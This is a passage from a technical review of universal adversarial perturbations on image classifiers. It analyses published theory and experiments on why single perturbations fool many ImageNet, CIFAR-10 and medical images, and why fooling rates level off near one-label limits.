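The first singular direction is the one along which the normals' squared components have the largest sum, the second is the one with the largest sum among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. If all normals were parallel, only $\sigma_1$ would differ from zero. The singular values decline slowly for a matrix of random unit vectors, but they declined much faster for CaffeNet's normals, which suggests that most of these normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space.

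Adding a random vector of norm 2,000 from this subspace, the span of the first 100 singular directions, fooled the classifier on nearly 38 percent of images not used for the decomposition, compared with 10 percent for a random vector from the whole space.

A rough calculation helps gauge this result. If every normal lay within the 100 dimensions and every image had one flat boundary at distance 50, a random vector of length 2,000 in the subspace would have a component along each normal that was approximately normally distributed with standard deviation $2000/\sqrt{100} = 200$. This component would exceed 50 about 40 percent of the time, so a subspace containing every normal would give about the measured rate. Even a much longer random vector could not raise the rate above 50 percent, because half of the time it would point away from the boundary. The agreement is partly luck, since the same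 model predicts almost no fooling by random vectors in the full space, where the measured rate was 10 percent. The model leaves out that real images lie at varying distances from several boundaries each.

The computed perturbation has a success rate of 85 percent, much higher than the 38 percent for a random direction in the subspace. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the difference to their algorithm, which looks for a good direction in the subspace instead of taking a random one. However, the algorithm isn't restricted to the subspace, and they don't report how much of the computed perturbation lies there.

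Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, ran a similar test on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. They built their matrix from perturbations computed for each input with the fast gradient sign method, which only coarsely approximate the true normals. A random vector from the span of the first five singular directions fooled the network on 36 percent of held-out images on average. For a network with adversarial training, whose training set included perturbed images with their correct labels, the singular values declined more slowly and the rate was only 1.7 percent. They conclude that the adversarially trained network has no shared direction for a universal perturbation to exploit. The comparison supports the geometric account, but adversarial training also moves the boundaries further from the images, and that alone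 would lower the fooling rate.

The formula squares each component, so the singular values are the same whether a normal is $n_i$ or $-n_i$. This limitation matters for the plateau. For the two-class linear classifier in the previous section, half the normals equal $w$ and half equal $-w$. The matrix has a single nonzero singular value, the strongest possible evidence of a shared direction, yet no universal perturbation can fool more than half the inputs. Quickly declining singular values therefore show that boundaries share an orientation, but not that one vector can push all images across them.

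### Directions that the network amplifies

A direction can also be dominant because the network amplifies it, regardless of where the decision boundaries are. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, built universal perturbations on this idea. For a small perturbation $\varepsilon$, the change in the output of a hidden layer is approximately $J(x)\,\varepsilon$, where the Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to the input. They looked for a single $\varepsilon$ that makes this change as large as possible over a small batch of images:

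$$\max_\varepsilon \sum_j \|J(x_j)\,\varepsilon\|_q^q \quad\text{with}\quad \|\varepsilon\|_p = L.$$

For $p=q=2$, the solution is the leading singular vector of the vertically stacked Jacobians. They used a generalised version with $p=\infty$ and, in most experiments, $q=10$. The method needs no labels or information about where the boundaries are.

With 64 images and an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 10, their best perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 52 percent of the ImageNet validation images, VGG-19 on 60 percent and ResNet50 on 44 percent. Tuning $q$ to about 5 raised the VGG-19 result to about 63 percent. With just 16 images, they reached 56 percent on that network, whereas the original algorithm reached about 20 percent with 128. Layers near the input gave the best results, and the perturbations resembled patterns of edges. The perturbation they computed for VGG-19 also worked better on VGG-16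 and ResNet50 than the ones they computed for those networks.

These results are good evidence that very different photographs share sensitive directions, because a handful of photographs is enough to find one. But the direction of greatest amplification is not the most effective universal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reached a fooling rate of 78 percent on both VGG networks with the same norm and a much larger sample. Khrulkov and Oseledets also found that a layer with a larger singular value did not necessarily yield a higher fooling rate. On VGG-16, the rate was 50 percent for the layer with the largest of four listed values and 52 percent for the layer with the smallest.

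For this method the two kinds of sweep are the same, because the solution for norm $L$ is $L$ times the solution for norm 1. Khrulkov and Oseledets tracked the network's output for a single image as they scaled up the perturbation, and the probability of the top label fell until it was about equal to that of the second. They noticed similar drops in some of the cases where the label did not change, so the perturbation affected the network's output for at least some of these images, but too weakly to fool it.

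### The graph of dominant labels

To see which labels the fooled images received, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with the 1,000 labels as its points. An arrow from label $i$ to label $j$ means that the perturbation sent most images of class $i$ to label $j$. The graph split into separate groups, and within each group most arrows pointed to a single label, which they called a dominant label. The attack was untargeted, so nobody had chosen these labels in advance.

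Some groups made visual sense. Of the two shown in detail, one consists largely of boxy household objects, including a microwave, a refrigerator, a wardrobe and a medicine chest. The other contains a platypus, a leopard, a digital clock and a space shuttle. Radji also found dominant labels in the 20-class replication, where images tended to move to a label of the same general kind, such as from cat to dog.

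There were several dominant labels, although the finding is usually simplified to a universal perturbation driving inputs towards one. Which of these labels an image received depended on its class, so at this strength the image still influenced the outcome. The graph shows only the most common new label for each class, so it is a poor guide to how many images kept their original labels. A class would have the same arrow whether 60 percent or all of its images went to that label.

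Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guessed that dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space, which would make them easy to reach from many starting points. In their review *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) checked this by drawing random points from a sphere whose radius matched the norm of typical photographs. The classifiers gave these points the dominant labels. They add that the dominant labels differ between classifiers and are not due to how the objects in those classes look. The result is consistent with the guess, which later experiments on speech commands tested in another way. But real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space, so a region's total volume is weak evidence of how close it comes to them.

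### Many different perturbations for one network

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their algorithm for finding universal perturbations five times on GoogLeNet, shuffling the sample each time. The five perturbations looked alike in style, but the cosine of the angle between any two (their normalised inner product) did not exceed 0.1, so the angle was at least 84 degrees. If universal perturbations exploited one dominant direction, the five runs should have found roughly the same vector.

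So no single direction can account for most of their length. For five unit vectors with pairwise inner products of at most 0.1 in size, the squared components along any one direction add up to at most $1 + 4\times 0.1 = 1.4$, an average of 0.28 per vector. For five exactly perpendicular vectors, the average would be at most 0.20. The perturbations could still share a smaller component. A perturbation of length 2,000 with 10 percent of its squared length along one direction has a component of about 630 there, much more than the 50 needed for a well-aligned boundary by the earlier estimate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not remove the shared component to measure how much it contributed to the fooling rate.

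Another of their experiments makes it less plausible that a single direction explains the vulnerability. They computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F, added them to about half of the training images, and trained the network on this mixture for five more passes. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2 percent, down from 93.7 percent before retraining. A second round with ten new perturbations gave 80.0 percent, and a third gave 79 percent, according to their poster. If one direction had been responsible, training against ten versions of it should have removed most of the vulnerability. In the poster, they attribute the small improvement to the diversity of universal perturbations.

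A subspace of around 100 dimensions fits these findings better than a single direction does, because it can contain many nearly perpendicular vectors that each align slightly with the normals of most images.

### From the subspace to a plateau

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues only "hypothesize" that universal perturbations exist "partly" because of the low-dimensional subspace. Fawzi and colleagues call the same idea a conjecture and add the curvature of the boundaries as another cause. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also presents the subspace as part of the reason such perturbations exist.

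The original paper doesn't discuss a plateau. Explaining one also requires assuming that the remaining images have normals outside the subspace, so that the perturbation moves them parallel to their boundaries and making it stronger doesn't help. Neither the original paper nor the review by Fawzi and colleagues provides evidence for this assumption. The matrix $N$ contains normals from both fooled and unfooled images, and neither paper compares the two groups.

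The claim isn't the only possibility. Let $e$ be the direction of the perturbation, scaled to length 1, and let $n$ be the unit normal pointing from an image to its nearest boundary, at distance $\rho$. If the boundary is flat, the perturbation crosses it at the norm

$$L = \frac{\rho}{e\cdot n},$$

provided that $e\cdot n$ is positive. If it is zero or negative, the perturbation never crosses. This gives four cases for a perturbation that lies within the subspace.

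| The image's normal | $e\cdot n$ | As the strength increases |
|---|---|---|
| in the subspace, leaning towards $e$ | positive | the label changes, later for more distant boundaries |
| in the subspace, leaning away from $e$ | negative | the image moves away from this boundary |
| in the subspace, nearly perpendicular to $e$ | close to zero | the label changes very late or never |
| outside the subspace | zero | the image moves parallel to this boundary |

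Only the last row matches the dominant-direction explanation of the plateau. The second row describes what happens in the two-class linear classifier. The case in the third row is hard to avoid in a subspace of 100 dimensions, because one vector cannot align closely with normals that point in many different directions. With 1,000 classes, an image has many boundaries besides the nearest, and a perturbation that moves it away from one may take it across another. This helps explain why fooling rates can be so far above 50 percent.

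For the fooling rate to level off permanently, as in the last row, the boundary normals of the unfooled images would have to be exactly perpendicular to the perturbation or have negative cosines with it, or the boundaries would have to curve. If the normals were merely unrelated to the perturbation, their cosines with it would be around 0.0026 in size, and about half would be positive. With a positive cosine of that size, the perturbation would cross a boundary at distance 50 when its norm reached roughly 20,000, the same as for a random vector. The fooling rate would then stay flat for a while and start to rise again. The CaffeNet graph ends at 10,000, too early to show such a rise.

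Gupta and colleagues give indirect evidence about which images resist. For each ImageNet class, they computed a separate perturbation to make images of that class lose their label. On VGG-16, these perturbations fooled 46 percent of images on average, but the rate was below 20 percent for 77 classes and above 80 percent for 37. A class's rate on ResNet-18 differed from its rate on VGG-16 by only about 11 percentage points on average, so much the same classes resisted on both networks. Resistance therefore seems to be a property of whole classes and not just of scattered unusual images. The resistant classes could have boundaries that are further away or whose normals point in unusual directions, or the method, which treats the network as linear, could approximate their boundaries badly.

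Anyone with the network could easily test the dominant-direction account directly. For each image that keeps its label, they would compute the shortest perturbation that changes the label, measure how much of it lies in the span of the first 100 singular directions, and check the sign of its inner product with $v$. A small share in that subspace would support the account, while a large share with a negative inner product would mean that the remaining images are sensitive to the same directions as the others but have to be perturbed the opposite way.

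## Flat and curved decision boundaries: the theory and its test on CIFAR-10

The four cases at the end of the previous section assume that the boundary near each image is flat. In *Robustness of Classifiers to Universal Perturbations* (2018), the published version of their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove one theorem for flat boundaries and one for curved ones, and test the curved-boundary explanation on CIFAR-10. The boundary's shape matters for the plateau because a perturbation parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it, while one that starts out parallel to a curved boundary may soon cross it.

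### The flat-boundary theorem

Both theorems assume that every input is the same distance from its nearest boundary, and use that distance as the unit of length. The shortest perturbation that changes the label of $x$, written $r(x)$, is therefore normal to the boundary and has length 1. In the flat model, at least one of $v$ and $-v$ changes the label of $x$ if $|r(x)\cdot v| \geq 1$ and $v$ is no longer than some radius $\rho$.

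Theorem 1 also requires the normals to lie near a subspace $S$ of $m$ dimensions: the part of each normal inside $S$ must have length at least $1-\xi$. (In earlier sections $\xi$ was the norm limit. Here it measures how far the normals leave the subspace.) If the flat model holds up to

$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta\,(1-\xi)}, \qquad e \approx 2.718,$$

then there is a vector $v$ of length at most $\rho$ with

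$$\mathbb{P}\big(k(x+v)\neq k(x)\ \text{ or }\ k(x-v)\neq k(x)\big) \geq 1-\delta.$$

The proof uses a random vector.

1. Draw $v$ at random from the vectors of length $\rho$ in $S$.
2. Fix an input. Only the part of its normal inside $S$ affects $r(x)\cdot v$, so one of the two signs works if the component of $v$ along that part is at least $1/(1-\xi)$ in size.
3. This component is typically about $\rho/\sqrt m$, and the probability that it is smaller than $\delta\rho/\sqrt{em}$ is at most $\delta$. The formula for $\rho$ makes this threshold equal to $1/(1-\xi)$.
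4. Each input therefore changes label with probability at least $1-\delta$. Averaged over all inputs, a random $v$ fools at least a share $1-\delta$, so some particular $v$ must do at least as well.

With $m=100$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\xi=0$, the theorem gives $\rho \approx 165$. A vector 165 times as long as the distance to the boundary is therefore enough to fool 90 percent of inputs, if the attacker may choose the sign for each one. For ImageNet pictures, whose boundary distance the previous section put at about 50, the vector would have a norm of about 8,200, four times the 2,000 used in the experiments. The bound is somewhat loose, since the component in step 3 is almost normally distributed in 100 dimensions and a direct calculation gives about 80 instead of 165. The norm would still be about 4,000.

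The theorem's bound is probably weaker for real networks. In a linear classifier with $K$ classes, every normal is proportional to a difference between two weight vectors, so the normals span at most $K-1$ dimensions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observe that a deep network's subspace typically has more dimensions than there are classes. With $m=999$ and the same $\delta$, the theorem gives a length of about 520, or a norm of 26,000 on ImageNet. This is more than their estimate for a random vector, so the theorem for flat boundaries can't explain why a norm of 2,000 works.

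The theorem doesn't produce a plateau either, because it assumes that almost every normal has a substantial component in $S$. Doubling the perturbation's length halves the upper bound on the share of inputs missed, for as long as the flat model holds. If a share $q$ of inputs had normals entirely outside $S$, as the dominant-direction explanation assumes, the proof would cover only the other inputs and guarantee a success rate of $(1-q)(1-\delta)$. That explanation also needs the boundaries to be flat.

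### What curvature adds

An input can be drawn as a dot on a sheet of paper, with the nearest point of the boundary one unit above it. The perturbation moves the dot to the right. If the boundary is a horizontal line, the dot never reaches it. If the boundary is an arch that comes down on both sides of the dot, the dot eventually crosses it, and would also do so if it moved left. If the boundary bends upwards like a bowl, the dot gets further away from it in both directions.

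Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the arch positive curvature. For a circular arch of radius $R$, the dot crosses after $\sqrt{2R-1}$ units, which is 3 units for $R=5$ and about 10 for $R=50$. So even a gentle arch is enough to fool the classifier on an input whose normal is exactly perpendicular to the perturbation. Left and right work equally well, so the attacker doesn't need to choose a sign for each input.

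Theorem 2 turns this picture into a guarantee. It requires a subspace $S$ of $m$ dimensions in which, for almost every input, the boundary curves around the input with strength at least $\kappa$ along a share $1-\beta$ of the directions. A larger $\kappa$ means a tighter arch. If the quadratic model of the boundary holds up to

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}},$$

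then a single vector $v$ of length at most $\rho$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}\big(k(x+v)\neq k(x)\big) \geq 1-\delta-\beta.$$

The theorem makes no assumption about the directions of the normals. A random vector of length $\rho$ in $S$ has a component along an input's normal that may point towards the boundary or away from it, and this component grows in proportion to $\rho$. The boundary's curvature always helps the attacker, and its contribution grows with $\rho^2$, so for a long enough vector it outweighs a component that points away from the boundary.

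The two theorems require very different perturbation lengths. The table uses $m=100$, $\xi=0$ and $\kappa=0.01$. In the quadratic model, this value of $\kappa$ corresponds to the arch of radius 50.

| $\delta$ | Flat boundary, either sign | Curved boundary, one vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 165 | 34 |
| 0.01 | 1,649 | 43 |
| 0.001 | 16,487 | 49 |

### Whether $\beta$ is the plateau

As the perturbation grows, $\delta$ shrinks towards zero but $\beta$ doesn't change. Even so, the theorem doesn't support the conclusion that the fooling rate levels off at $1-\beta$, or that the inputs that aren't fooled are those whose boundaries don't curve in the right way.

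The theorem gives a lower bound on the success rate. An input that fails the curvature condition may still change its label, because the boundary may curve only a little less than $\kappa$, or be flat but tilted so that the perturbation crosses it, or the perturbation may push the input across a different boundary. If $\beta$ is 0.2, the theorem guarantees a success rate of nearly 80 percent, but the actual rate could be 99 percent.

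The value of $\beta$ also depends on $\kappa$. A weaker curvature requirement fails in fewer directions, so lowering $\kappa$ can reduce $\beta$ but never increase it, and it requires a larger $\rho$. A longer perturbation can't reduce $\beta$ for a fixed $\kappa$, but it allows a smaller $\kappa$ and may therefore reduce $\beta$ that way. A classifier therefore has a range of values of $\beta$, and no particular one gives the height of a plateau.

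Also, $\beta$ is a share of directions, whereas the plateau concerns a share of inputs. Suppose the condition fails in 10 percent of directions for every input. If these directions are the same for all inputs, an attacker can avoid them and fool the classifier on every input. If they vary between inputs, each direction may fail on about 10 percent of inputs. The proof uses only the average over random vectors, so it gives the same guarantee in both cases.

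Finally, the theorem applies only up to the radius $\rho$. A strong enough perturbation normally makes an unclipped ReLU network give every input the same label $t$, as derived in the section on linear classifiers. Inputs that originally had label $t$ then keep it, but the quadratic model would count them as fooled, so the model must stop holding for them by the time the perturbation is that strong. The theorem is therefore compatible with a success rate that levels off, keeps rising or falls beyond $\rho$.

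### The LeNet experiment

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the curvature account on LeNet, a small image network, trained on CIFAR-10. They took 100 training images and found the nearest point on the decision boundary for each. At that point they computed the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the difference between the two logits that are equal there. They kept the part of each Hessian that acts along the boundary and averaged the 100 resulting matrices. The eigenvectors of this average with the largest eigenvalues are the directions along which the boundary curves most around the images on average.

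These directions carried over to new images. On 1,000 validation images, the average curvature was clearly positive along random directions in the span of the first few eigenvectors. The researchers then drew random vectors from this span and scaled them to one fifth of the length at which ordinary random noise fools most images. These vectors fooled nearly 85 percent of validation images. The original algorithm needed at least 2,000 training images to reach a comparable rate. Random vectors of the same length from the subspace of normals fooled fewer images.

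This is much better evidence for shared curvature than the singular values were for shared normals. The 85 percent rate is far above the 50 percent limit for random vectors in the model with one flat boundary per image. With ten classes, however, each image has other boundaries that the vectors might also cross. Vectors drawn from the curved subspace were also nearly perpendicular to one another, with inner products below 0.1, like the five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet.

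Universal perturbations from the original algorithm also fit the theory, even though the algorithm doesn't use curvature. The decision boundaries of LeNet and CaffeNet had strong positive curvature in cross-sections along these perturbations and were nearly flat in cross-sections along random directions.

The experiment is less informative about the plateau, because the main comparison used a single strength. Suppose the network's predictions were spread evenly over the ten classes and all perturbed images received the same label. The one-label limit would then be 90 percent, and images that already had that label could account for up to 10 of the 15 percentage points of unfooled images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't report which labels the perturbed images received. Their curvature measurement averages over fooled and unfooled images, so the boundaries might bend away from the images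 that kept their labels.

### Directions that belong to a class

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, repeated the curvature calculation separately for each class. For "frog", for example, they pushed images with other labels to their boundaries with "frog" and averaged the Hessians there. They then added growing multiples of the resulting directions to many images and recorded the logits.

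In a CIFAR-10 network, one direction looked like faint diamond-shaped stripes. Adding or subtracting this pattern made the network classify a deer as a "frog". The "frog" logit rose steadily with strength whether the pattern was added or subtracted, and its curve had almost the same shape for different images, only shifted up or down. Along negatively curved directions, the "frog" logit fell instead, and the network stopped classifying frogs as frogs. Flat directions had no visible effect on the logits over a wide range of strengths.

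Jetley and colleagues suggest that the symmetry arises because contrast is often reversed in natural images. For example, a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds. They expect the symmetry to be weaker for MNIST, where the contrast between digit and background never reverses.

They describe the logit of class $c$ as approximately a sum of two parts,

$$f_c(x) \approx G(x\cdot d) + H(x_\perp),$$

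where $d$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $x_\perp$ is the rest of the image. Since the first part hardly depends on the rest of the image, adding $d$ moves very different images towards the same class. This, they argue, explains the dominant labels that the original ImageNet experiments found without looking for them.

Their result also suggests a simple model of the plateau. Suppose that a perturbation of strength $s$ improves the position of class $c$ relative to every other label by the same amount $g(s)$ for all images. Let $D(x)$ be the amount by which the logit of $c$ initially falls short of the highest logit. An image then changes its label to $c$ once $g(s)$ exceeds $D(x)$, and the fooling rate is

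$$F(s) = \mathbb{P}\big(0 < D(x) < g(s)\big).$$

This is the formula for the two-class linear classifier with $g(s)$ in place of the strength, except that both signs of the perturbation now favour the same class. If $g$ keeps growing, the fooling rate approaches the one-label limit. If $g$ flattens over the tested range, images with a larger initial shortfall keep their labels and the plateau is lower. In both cases the unfooled images still respond to the direction, but they either had the favoured label already or needed a bigger push than the direction supplies.

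The model is an idealisation. For whole datasets, Jetley and colleagues plotted the medians and the 30th and 70th percentiles of the logits, which could miss a minority of images that respond differently. As they point out, their "curvature" is also an approximation, because the boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces. They estimate the curvature from differences between nearby gradients, which in effect smooths the corners, so the estimate may not hold for much stronger perturbations.

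A further experiment makes it less likely that the unfooled images simply lack sensitivity to the dominant directions. Jetley and colleagues kept only the images' components along the most curved directions for each class. In many cases, the network needed relatively few of these directions to classify about as well as before. Per-input and universal perturbations also had much of their length in the subspaces these directions span. The network thus uses the same directions to recognise ordinary images as attackers use to fool it. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists this work among the geometric explanations of universal perturbations rather than the feature-based ones, but the work supports both.

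In another of their tests, the fooling rate of badly aligned perturbations rose slowly with strength. They computed per-input perturbations for AlexNet, then shrank the perturbed images from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again before classification, which destroyed part of each perturbation. The fooling rate was 42 percent at the original strength, 75 percent at five times that strength and 88 percent at ten times. Someone who stopped testing at a lower strength could easily have mistaken this slow rise for a ceiling.

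### Conditions under which some inputs never change

Dohmatob and colleagues criticise the curvature theorems because the theorems' conditions refer to the nearest boundary point of each input, which is hard to find in practice. Their own theory uses the gradient of the classifier's score $f$ at the input itself. It covers classifiers with two labels and counts only inputs on the positive side, where $f(x)>0$. The margin, $f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, estimates the input's distance to the boundary.

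Their main theorem has three conditions, written here with different letters to avoid a clash with those above:

- for all but a share $q$ of inputs, the part of the gradient inside the attacker's subspace $V$ has at least a fraction $a$ of the gradient's length;
- for all but a share $h$ of inputs, the gradient has length at least $g_0$;
- the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

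For any strength $\varepsilon$ up to $a g_0/L$, the fooling rate is then at least

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{margin} \leq a\varepsilon/2\big) - q - h.$$

Like $\beta$, the shares $q$ and $h$ don't shrink as strength increases, and they limit the guarantee but not the actual success rate. The attacker can also choose a different vector in $V$ for each input, which a universal perturbation doesn't allow. Even if $V$ is a single line, the attacker can choose the sign and length separately for every input.

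Dohmatob and colleagues show that they can't remove the cap on $\varepsilon$ in general. Their counterexample is a classifier that labels inputs negative inside a ball and positive outside it. In a two-dimensional version, the ball is a disk of radius 1, the positive inputs are spread evenly around a circle of radius 2 with the same centre, and the attacker can only move them horizontally. Only inputs less than one unit above or below the centre can reach the disk. These are a third of the inputs, so the fooling rate stops at 33 percent however strong the attack is. If the attacker has to add the same vector to every input, the rate eventually falls to zero, because a long enough vector carries inputs through the disk and out the other side.

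This is a real plateau caused by geometry, and Dohmatob and colleagues also give a condition under which it is certain. If $f$ is convex, its graph lies above each of its tangent planes, so

$$f(x+v) \geq f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot v.$$

When $v$ is perpendicular to the gradient, the last term is zero and the score can't fall, so the input stays positive at every strength. This is the dominant-direction explanation in rigorous form. It relies on convexity, which makes the boundary bend away from the positive inputs, like the bowl in the earlier picture. If the boundary is an arch instead, the same perpendicular perturbation succeeds. Showing that an image's normal lies outside the dominant subspace therefore doesn't prove that the image is out of reach.

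A sphere is an arch for the inputs inside it and a bowl for those outside. In 784 dimensions, if the outside inputs lay at twice the ball's radius in random directions, practically none could reach the ball along a given line. Inputs inside the ball can leave it in almost any direction, as the section on linear classifiers mentioned. Dohmatob and colleagues extend that result to a positive region of any shape that is compact (closed and of finite extent) and has inputs spread uniformly over it. If $R$ is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the region, some vector of length $0.4R$ moves at least 98 percent of the inputs out of the region in 784 dimensions. The fooling rate for the positive class does not level off below 100 percent.

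Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a similarly one-sided result for a flat boundary between two classes, each spread over a ball of radius 1. If a perturbation moves one input some distance past the boundary, it very probably also moves another input of the same class across. For uniformly distributed inputs with 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, a distance of 0.1 past the boundary makes this probability at least 95 percent. The theorem doesn't cover the other class, so it is consistent with the 50 percent limit for two equally common classes.

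It is uncertain how far these results apply to networks in use. Dohmatob and colleagues verify their conditions for wide ReLU networks with random weights in all but the last layer, and for two-layer networks whose weights barely change during training. They leave fully trained networks and more than two classes to future work. In an experiment on a fully trained LeNet that distinguished the digits 0 and 8, the measured fooling rates stayed above the theory's lower bounds. The gradients of 1,000 examples had one direction much stronger than the rest, and the fooling rate of perturbations along that direction rose quickly with their strength.

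## Medical images with two, four and seven classes

Medical image classifiers often choose among only a few diagnoses, so their one-label limits are well below 100 percent. We can therefore check whether measured fooling rates stop at those limits. The most useful results for this check come from Hirano and colleagues, who attacked seven networks on three kinds of images.

| Images | Classes | Test images | Class sizes | Strength in the main results |
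|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 7 | 3,015 | unequal, 67% ordinary moles | 4% |
| Retinal scans | 4 | 3,360 | 840 each | 6% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 540 | 270 each | 4% |

Strength is again a percentage of the average image norm. For the X-rays, 4 percent allows a change of about 10 per pixel under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the same as in the ImageNet experiments. Hirano and colleagues took seven networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on the medical images. The networks' average accuracy was 87.3 percent on skin lesions, 95.8 percent on retinal scans and 98.4 percent on X-rays. The search for a perturbation was the same as in the ImageNet experiments, but with a method that needs less computation to find each image's push, and a cap of 15 passes.

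### Fooling rates and the one-label limit

Hirano and colleagues plotted fooling rate against strength only for Inception V3. The rate rose quickly on all three image sets, exceeding 80 percent at a strength of 4 percent on skin lesions and X-rays, and reaching about 70 percent at a strength of 6 percent on retinal scans. They don't discuss the curves beyond those points. For the other six networks, they give results at only one strength per image set, which show how close a rate is to the limit but not whether it has stopped rising.

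Each cell gives the fooling rate under an $\ell_2$ limit, then under an $\ell_\infty$ limit.

| Network | Skin lesions | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 92.2% / 90.0% | 70.2% / 73.9% | 81.7% / 79.8% |
| VGG16 | 87.6% / 86.4% | 72.4% / 74.9% | 49.8% / 50.0% |
| VGG19 | 89.2% / 87.0% | 72.8% / 74.7% | 49.3% / 49.3% |
| ResNet50 | 91.9% / 87.9% | 71.2% / 74.8% | 72.6% / 73.0% |
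| Inception ResNet V2 | 94.5% / 90.3% | 69.6% / 74.0% | 78.0% / 77.0% |
| DenseNet 121 | 93.8% / 82.9% | 68.8% / 73.0% | 69.8% / 71.7% |
| DenseNet 169 | 93.8% / 84.2% | 50.3% / 72.3% | 67.6% / 71.3% |

The retinal scans fit the one-label limit best. With four equally common labels, the limit is 75 percent whichever label is dominant, and 13 of the 14 fooling rates lie between 68.8 and 74.9 percent. The dominant label differed between networks. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, Inception V3 labeled most perturbed scans as abnormal blood vessel growth and ResNet50 labeled most of them as diabetic swelling, yet their fooling rates were one percentage point apart. The perturbation computed for Inception V3 fooled the other networks on only about 2 percent of scans, so it did not exploit a direction common to all of them. If the plateau depended on how many scans faced a network's dominant direction,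 there would be no reason to expect such different attacks to level off at the same rate.

The limit depends on how often a network gives each label to unperturbed images, which the class sizes only approximate. Random perturbations allow a check of this approximation, because they changed at most 1.4 percent of the labels on retinal scans under the $\ell_2$ limit. With random perturbations added, the seven networks labeled 24 to 25 percent of the scans as abnormal vessel growth and 25 to 26 percent as normal, so one quarter is a good estimate for these two labels.

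The exception among the retinal results is DenseNet 169, with a rate of 50.3 percent under the $\ell_2$ limit. A targeted attack on the same network shows that this low rate came from a weak search rather than a plateau. With the same norm and strength, a perturbation aimed at abnormal vessel growth made the network assign that label to 92.7 percent of scans. Only about 24 percent had the label before, so the targeted perturbation changed the labels of at least 68 percent of the scans, which means the untargeted search missed a better universal perturbation.

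The skin lesions are harder to interpret because the limit depends on which label is dominant. Under the $\ell_2$ constraint, VGG16 labeled most perturbed images as benign keratosis, a harmless growth that makes up 11.1 percent of the test set. That puts the one-label limit at about 88.9 percent, and the measured success rate was 87.6 percent. But class sizes are a poorer guide here to how often VGG16 assigns each label. With random perturbations, it labeled about 72 percent of the images as ordinary moles, although only 67 percent are moles. The limit for benign keratosis could easily be a few points higher or lower, so the close match may be partly luck.

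Inception V3 instead assigned most skin images to two rare labels, which together make up 4.5 percent of the test set. If it had assigned every image to one of them, the fooling rate would have been at least 95 percent. The measured rate was 92.2 percent, so a few percent of the images probably kept another label. Hirano and colleagues suggest that rare labels become dominant because assigning every image to a rare label gives the highest fooling rate. This can't be the whole explanation, since benign keratosis is tied with melanoma as the second most common class.

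### X-rays that switch labels in both directions

On the chest X-rays, the two VGG networks had fooling rates of 49 to 50 percent, almost exactly the limit for two equally common labels. The rates were again nearly identical even though the dominant labels differed. Under the $\ell_2$ constraint, VGG16 labeled most perturbed X-rays "pneumonia" and VGG19 labeled most of them "normal".

The other five networks had success rates of 68 to 82 percent on the same X-rays, which would be impossible if every perturbed image received the same label. The rate of 81.7 percent on Inception V3 means that at least about 60 percent of the X-rays with each label switched to the other. The confusion matrix, which counts how often images of each true class receive each label, confirms this. With the same perturbation added to every image, Inception V3 labeled most healthy lungs "pneumonia" and most diseased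 lungs "normal".

No linear classifier can do this, but a small nonlinear example shows how it can happen. Suppose a classifier has the score

$$s(x) = x_1(1-x_2)$$

and answers "pneumonia" when the score is positive. All unperturbed inputs have $x_2=0$, and $x_1$ is $+2$ for diseased lungs and $-2$ for healthy ones. Adding 2 to $x_2$ turns the score into $-x_1$, so every label flips. The perturbation lowers positive scores and raises negative ones, because its effect depends on the rest of the input.

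A curved boundary like those in the previous section also allows this, but only if it bends differently in different places. For example, it could curve around the healthy X-rays in one part of the input space and around the diseased ones in another.

Such a two-way swap probably can't continue as the perturbation grows without limit, because a strong enough perturbation normally gives every input the same label. If the perturbation's direction is held fixed while its strength increases, the fooling rate for Inception V3 on X-rays should therefore eventually fall from 82 percent towards 50.

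### The same network with and without a plateau at 50 percent

*Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, a follow-up by the same researchers, shows that the level of the plateau also depends on the images used to compute the perturbation. They attacked the same Inception V3 network for X-rays, but computed the perturbation from 100,000 everyday photographs converted to greyscale. Its fooling rate levelled off at about 50 percent because the network labelled most of the perturbed X-rays "normal". The perturbation computed from X-rays made the network misclassify almost all the X-rays.

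They attribute the difference to the network's labels for the photographs. It classified about 80 percent of them as "pneumonia", so a perturbation that turned everything into "normal" would fool it on about 80 percent. Making the remaining 20 percent switch the other way would have added little. On the X-rays, where the two labels are equally common, the same perturbation could fool it on only about half. Perturbations made from photographs also fooled ResNet50 and VGG16 about 50 percent of the time, and "normal" was the dominant label for them too.

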